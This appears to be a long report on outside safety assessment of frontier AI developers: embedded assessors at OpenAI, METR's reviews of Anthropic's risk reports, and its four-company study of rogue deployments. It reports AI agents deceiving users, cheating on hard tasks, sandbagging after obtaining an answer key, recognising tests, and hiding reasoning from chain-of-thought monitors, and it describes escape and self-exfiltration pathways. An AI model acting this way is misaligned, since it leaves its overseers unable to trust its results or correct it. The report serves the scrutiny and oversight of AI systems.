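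| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal while it is being trained? | Model internals during training runs | Publishes as the collaboration progresses |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It is a sensible place to look because OpenAI found in its own inquiry that such rewards had sometimes encouraged agents to exploit their environment. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to the newsletter writer thezvi.

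Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will have access to the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning where available and the rewards it received. Access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would expose intellectual property, but not simply because the material looks bad.

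The limits on which models and periods an assessor can examine could matter. The claim that models have never attempted subversion in internal use covers every model the company runs, so a search of selected models over selected months can refute it but not confirm it. If the agreed list had left out the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, an assessor could have worked carefully and found little.

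*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will work onsite at OpenAI and study how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend). Transluce may study unreleased models but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second visit, if it happens, would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

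OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this agreement an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, each of which will list the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

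On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team can talk to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. There are further limits on publishing what employees say.

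thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the conversations were happening at all, given what Altman had already promised.

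OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says its protocols, which it drew up with input from the assessors, balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

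Ahmad may well be right about depth. But the critics mainly object to the breadth of access, and there the terms fall short of "employee-like" in any ordinary sense, since an employee can read the company's messages and walk over to a colleague's desk. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because the open letter had been public for two months and Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier. Security is a better reason for caution, but it does not explain why OpenAI must be brought in before an employee who wants to talk to Apollo can do so.

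OpenAI has let in four outside organisations, which partly meets the letter's request for several evaluators. At Anthropic, only METR had employee-like access in October, and the company described its other partnerships as early-stage. But none of OpenAI's four is looking at biological weapons, while Anthropic has brought in SecureBio for that. Despite his criticisms, thezvi calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

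Doubts about Apollo's pilot persisted into December, when researchers at Nightingale said that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo's right to explain its limits will matter a lot, because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive result for a clean one.

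### How independent the assessors are

Both companies chose their own assessors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform set of rules and must manage their own conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

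The closest thing to a common rulebook is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard of about 19 pages from the AI Evaluator Forum. It bars the developer under evaluation from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist includes questions such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. On access, the letter's signatories go further than AEF-1 by demanding employee-level access, and they cite AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise conditions for credible evaluation.

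Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many gaps. Its employment question covers only the present, so it misses someone who has just left the company or hopes to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous four years. Bak-Coleman cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. He also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist did not mention his recent employment.

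AEF-1's ban on control applies to the developer under evaluation but does not expressly cover its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

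These examples show that the checklist can miss a conflict, but not that any conflict changed a finding. An honest evaluator could still disclose a job offer under the standard's general duty, and Bak-Coleman's source for the METR case is METR's own disclosures page. But a dishonest evaluator could answer every question truthfully without revealing a conflict. Adding a look-back period and a question about job offers would be easy. The hope of being invited back is harder to deal with, as Bak-Coleman recognises, because no disclosure form can remove it.

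METR comes closest to financial independence. It takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts free access to models and large amounts of free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. METR could use donations to pay for usage of public models but not to buy access to unreleased ones, so a company would harm METR's work more by withdrawing access than by charging for usage.

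Critics have also attacked the assessors' social ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the risks of AI. Several of METR's main funders have links to the movement, and some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These ties could bias METR in opposite directions, because donors who fear AI might welcome alarming findings, while staff might hesitate to embarrass former colleagues. Few people can do this work without having worked at a developer, so waiting periods would exclude less of the available expertise than a rule against former employees.

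Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is the hardest to reconcile with the open letter. The letter's signatories said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Even if Accenture's evaluators are scrupulous, their employer could lose much more than an evaluation contract by offending Anthropic.

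### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that employee-level access gives auditors as much to read as an employee has, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. He expects a small team that also designs its own tests to spend most of its time keeping up and to leave something unreviewed. He welcomes the arrangement but regards it as a pilot. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls it the best news he has seen all week in the same article.

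Krell's objection is strongest against a general verdict on the company. A team of six can answer a few well-chosen questions thoroughly, as three people did on the Hugging Face attack, with AI agents doing much of the reading. But a team of six cannot read everything a developer's staff and models produce, so it has to sample, and readers need to know how it chose the sample.

More money will not quickly solve the problem. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. METR now has commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI developers compete with it for many of the same researchers.

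## Reviewing a company's own risk report

A small team can accomplish more when the developer has already written down its argument. In a structured risk review, outsiders check a developer's risk report claim by claim against stated criteria. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports this way five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and its early reviews describe the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it.

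### How a review works

The reviewers start by restating the company's argument as separate claims. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) splits the argument into its conclusions, three general claims about the model, and a claim about each of nine "risk pathways". In one pathway a model poisons the training data of its successors, and in another it copies itself out of the company's control. A long report can seem convincing while depending on one weak step, and splitting up the argument makes that step easier to find.

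The reviewers then list the evidence for each claim and ask the company for information that isn't public. For the pilot, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment depended on, and asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one, and why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that researchers knew of nothing essential that METR had not heard. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. The checklist makes omissions riskier because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without saying anything false, but would have to lie to confirm that no such fact exists.

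Reviewers then question the people who wrote the report. METR's staff shared a Slack channel with Anthropic's and raised more than two dozen points about one report. Some points took several exchanges to settle.

METR then judges the main claims on three dimensions:

| Dimension | What METR asks |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Does the report explain its evidence clearly, or does it leave ambiguities that more information could easily settle? |
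| Analytical rigor | Do the reasoning and analysis support the claim, and does the report express the right amount of confidence in them? |
| Agreement with claim | Overall, does evidence from the report or from other sources strongly support the claim? |

METR grades each problem on the first two dimensions by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the conclusion. A critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. On the third dimension, METR also considers evidence from outside the report, so it can agree with a claim while finding the company's argument for it poor.

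Finally, METR publishes its disagreements. It shows the company a draft first, and the company can fix its report before anyone else reads the criticism. An earlier draft of the pilot review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. For each of the two reports it reviewed in spring 2026, METR published one review of the original report and another of the corrected version. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original, which gives a better idea of how well the company reasons without outside help.

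### October 2025: the pilot report on sabotage

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

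METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also received estimates of how much the scale of training had grown between models, though it could not verify them. METR agreed that the risk was low.

The main disagreement was about whether a model could deceive without its written reasoning showing it. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a bad motive everywhere without planning the concealment in writing. METR replied that some deception needs no plan. Training might teach a model to leave a bad motive unmentioned or to recognise a test immediately, and neither would appear in the chain of thought. If so, Anthropic's tests would be less reassuring than the report claimed.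 METR still thought such deception unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. In its checklist answers, Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure is a problem because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may only learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem alongside its Haiku 4.5 model. METR said afterwards that its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication within the company. Miscommunication can make an answer wrong without anyone being dishonest, and a reviewer who accepted this one would have passed the error on to the public.

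### March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6

Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and said they had little influence on its conclusions.

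METR's biggest doubt was about the alignment assessment, the tests and monitoring that Anthropic used to look for dangerous goals. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic said it largely avoided this problem by generating fresh scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognise these as artificial too, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often they did and how that recognition changed their behaviour.

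METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt the assessment's sensitivity. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment, but METR marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". The doubt also applied to Anthropic's case on three of the eight pathways in this report, which relied on the same assessment.

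The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic's private answers to METR settled some issues but complicated others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but thought it slightly more likely that the report's other experiments contained uncaught errors.

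Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues but kept both of its major objections. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly full coverage.

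### May 2026: a sound conclusion without adequate support

METR's next review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A model that could do research unaided might speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, and so could not fully automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

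METR received an unpublished supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a survey of 16 staff. The survey was the company's main evidence, because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates the central claims as follows:

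| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| Research automated by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

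METR accepted the premise and the conclusion, but was not convinced that the conclusion followed from the premise, for two main reasons. First, Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI would automate AI research before it automated, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI and human experts in several fields. Second, Anthropic had treated full automation as the danger point, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

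METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. But evidence from public use is available only after release, and if Opus 4.6 had been more dangerous than Anthropic thought, that evidence would have been a series of incidents. Weak support is a problem even when the conclusion is correct, because the same method of argument may give the same answer about a dangerous model.

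Anthropic's original report counted one employee's missing survey answer as a "no", which METR graded as a significant issue. It also left out the word "modest" when describing the technical improvements that one survey question allowed for. METR expected Anthropic to fix both errors and removed these criticisms from its updated review. Neither correction affected the two gaps in the argument, and METR's verdict was the same in both versions of its review.

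Anthropic made a larger change in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety framework. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic could reach that point with people still directing the work, so the threshold takes account of METR's objection about acceleration. It is unclear whether METR's review prompted the change.

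METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the February report nor METR's review covered.

### October 2026: misalignment in the August report

Anthropic's 186-page August report covered three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026): misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment section, Anthropic set out its case as eight numbered claims, which left reviewers less to do. One claim was that its models were very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. The section also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which had been METR's main worry in March.

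Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work for METR relatively lightweight. They had only the internal version of the report because they started before Anthropic announced its employee-like access for METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questions the methodology but agrees that the risk is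 low.

The report includes a review by a copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had broader access than METR's reviewers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code. Mythos 5 was also one of the models whose risk the section assessed. Its review may have found real errors, but it can't replace one by an outsider with the same access, especially when the question is whether such models can be trusted.

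### November 2026: automated research again

METR had much better access for the section on automated research. It spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using test scores for unreleased models and interviews with the researchers building them. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached its threshold for acceleration. METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already reached it, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

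METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the underlying investigation. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Taken literally, those figures make it a close call whether that use produced two years' progress in one. Its contribution falls a little short of that threshold at METR's best guess but well past it at the top of the range. The figures describe October, three months after the date that Anthropic's claim was about.

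METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the official review. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that, based on her reading of the investigation and of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising an analysis by the company itself, including where it stood against its safety framework.

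In May, METR used outside evidence to support a conclusion that Anthropic had argued for badly. In November, it used Anthropic's internal data to make its own estimate and came to doubt one of the company's claims. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check that estimate as easily as the objections from May.

### How a company could get past the reviewers

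A structured review starts from the company's framing. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August report, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls odd. A reviewer who works through the report claim by claim therefore has no claim about cyberattacks to rate. METR does point out gaps within a section. In the pilot, for example, it said that Anthropic had paid too little attention to whether a model might steer safety researchers in the wrong direction instead of sabotaging their experiments. But METR distinguished this kind of critique from a "holistic" assessment, in which outsiders build their own case for or against a model's safety.

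The reviewers also depend on what the company sends them. After reading Anthropic's checklist answers in 2025, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, which is too few to rule out much misrepresentation. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

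When METR published the pilot review, it said that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. A dishonest developer could mislead reviewers without forging anything, by leaving one team's results out of the file or wording a claim so narrowly that it was true but no longer reassuring.

Developers can also decide whether a review happens at all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. thezvi noted that the trust had not done so and urged it to request one next time. A review commissioned by the trust would at least not depend on the managers whose argument was being reviewed.

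### SecureBio and weapons risk

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons and acknowledged that it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio's pilot review covers the corresponding chapter of the August report.

The same steps can work in this field, but with different evidence. To judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, reviewers may need trials that compare people working with and without AI, and biologists who can tell whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. They also have to assess the safeguards. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. A general AI evaluator could check that number but would need a specialist to judge how much danger those conversations could have created.

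Publication is also harder, because a detailed explanation of why a filter fails could help someone get around it. SecureBio could partly solve this by using METR's format, publishing a rating for each of Anthropic's claims and keeping the hazardous reasons private. An attacker would learn little from a rating of "significant issue".

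## Assessing a whole company instead of one model

Outsiders can review a risk report only if the company writes one, and can test a model before release only if the company plans to release it. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a test scheduled for launch would not have covered it. METR had started working on this gap before the attack. In a company-wide assessment, outsiders examine a developer's models, its internal use of them and its safeguards together, at regular intervals, whether or not a product is about to launch.

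### Why a test before release is not enough

Developers use new models internally before selling them, and may never sell the most powerful ones. An agent with an employee's access to code and computing power could do damage inside the company before any customer had used it. METR took this position as early as January 2025, in a post listed on its *Updates* page that called pre-deployment testing "not an adequate framework" for managing AI risk.

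A test of the model alone also leaves out the company's defences. Rob Wiblin points out in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that such tests measure a model's abilities and behaviour, while its opportunity to cause harm depends on the company's security. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, the files someone would need to run a copy of the model elsewhere. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not yet have introduced it.

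Risk also depends on how staff use the models, so two companies could run identical models and face very different risks. Wiblin says that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act with the user's own permissions and without stopping to ask, because the work goes faster.

Safeguards mattered less when models were too unreliable to do much harm by themselves. Wiblin argues that this was less true by 2026, so safety depended more on what each company did to stop its agents from doing harm. He adds that transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover a model only once its developer starts selling it. If he is right, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use, and those laws would not require it to tell the public anything about the model.

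METR (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity", and to combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Periodic assessments can still miss a lot. METR designed its method for use every six months, according to 80,000 Hours, but Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Tests of individual models therefore remain useful between assessments, and METR continued to run them, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and on Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

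### METR's pilot at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first company-wide exercise, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The resulting Frontier Risk Report is more than 300 pages long. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes it as the first independent industry-wide assessment of the risk that developers lose control of AI agents.

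Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI was improving. METR's staff ran their own tests and combined the results with the companies' information, public documents and findings from an earlier exercise inside Anthropic. They then wrote a private report for each company. Once each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

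The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

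**Means.** METR used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They completed tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

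They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs.

To assess motive, METR relied mainly on real incidents, including some that companies reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. For each incident, METR asked how far the agent had knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and what the agent had done to avoid detection.

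METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, a model obtained the answer key and made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. Developers usually report much lower rates. Wiblin's explanation is that cheating becomes this common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible, so tests with solvable tasks will understate the problem.

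METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. If an agent did start a rogue deployment, its most likely motive would be to get the computing power it needed to complete its task.

**Opportunity.** METR used information from the four companies about their models' design to establish that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Reading that reasoning was therefore likely to catch misbehaviour, and the companies' monitoring systems had already caught many instances. However, outside testers have found flaws in companies' internal monitoring.

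METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The word "plausibly" is important because METR was judging what agents could do and did not report finding a rogue deployment under way. The reassuring half of the conclusion depended heavily on the agents' poor judgement and clumsiness. Companies are working hard to fix both weaknesses, so this protection declines as their products improve.

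Much of the evidence was new to outsiders. The public could already read the documents that developers publish with new models, but could not test the four companies' best internal models or learn about incidents that the companies had disclosed only to METR. The information about chains of thought was particularly valuable because an outsider cannot show by testing alone that a model is unable to reason at length in private. METR says this access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

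The Hugging Face attack came two months after METR published the report on 19 May. OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so the attack does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. But the attack closely matched METR's earlier finding about motive, since the agents were trying to pass a very hard test.

### The option to leave silently

METR let each company leave the pilot at any point before the company approved non-public information for the public report. METR had written its private reports by then, so a company could read the findings about itself and withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

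Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were the only companies that started the pilot. If a fifth company left after a bad result, the published report describes the safer members of a larger group. METR's conclusions can be right about these four companies and still not show how common the same problems are among AI developers.

The exit option may also have affected what METR wrote about the companies that stayed, because a company that can leave without explanation has bargaining power over how it is described. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and smaller decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons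 between companies on capabilities or safety.

Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but readers lose more when a report avoids comparisons. One of the best reasons to assess companies is that their safeguards differ, and a single conclusion about all four gives a customer or legislator little idea which company has the most to fix. The private reports may have shown each company how much it had to fix.

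A commenter on METR's online summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That fairly describes a voluntary pilot. Still, all four companies stayed for a conclusion that must have been unwelcome, so the option to leave did not keep out all unfavorable findings. That option may also have persuaded cautious companies to try something with no precedent. In later rounds, METR could name the participants before the work begins, so that companies could still leave but the public would know if they did.

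### An 11-week investigation at Anthropic

METR's second large exercise, the investigation behind its November review of Anthropic's risk report, focused on one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing to that pace. The faster a company improves its models, the sooner it replaces the ones assessors have examined, and the sooner their safety findings go out of date. Progress could also compound if AI helps build better AI that speeds up the research further.

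METR had already debated the question using public evidence. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was worth as much as before, all his models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

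The investigation gave METR better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who conducted roughly 15 interviews. As thezvi quotes METR's list, the data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- past gains in the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods;
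- the computing power used in training, and the number of staff;
- the amount of code that teams produced and the amount they spent running AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who, in its view, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. But the interviews, by agreement, excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR had tested internal models itself in the four-company pilot, but here it relied on scores from Anthropic's records.

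### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
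| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. That assumption matters because an index of ability has no natural unit, so a rise of ten points among the strongest models may represent more or less progress than the same rise among weaker ones. When METR changed the assumption, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range in METR's overall judgement is therefore a better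 guide to its uncertainty than the interval around 1.9.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two possible reasons why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. A slow period before October 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate exceeded the figure for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR knew the three recent ones only as Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October.

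The unreleased models also made a lasting acceleration look more likely. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace.

All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, where a grader can easily tell whether an answer is right. METR is uncertain how they relate to wider real-world ability. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

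### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It was much less certain how much each of the remaining causes had contributed. Its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 is subjective. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

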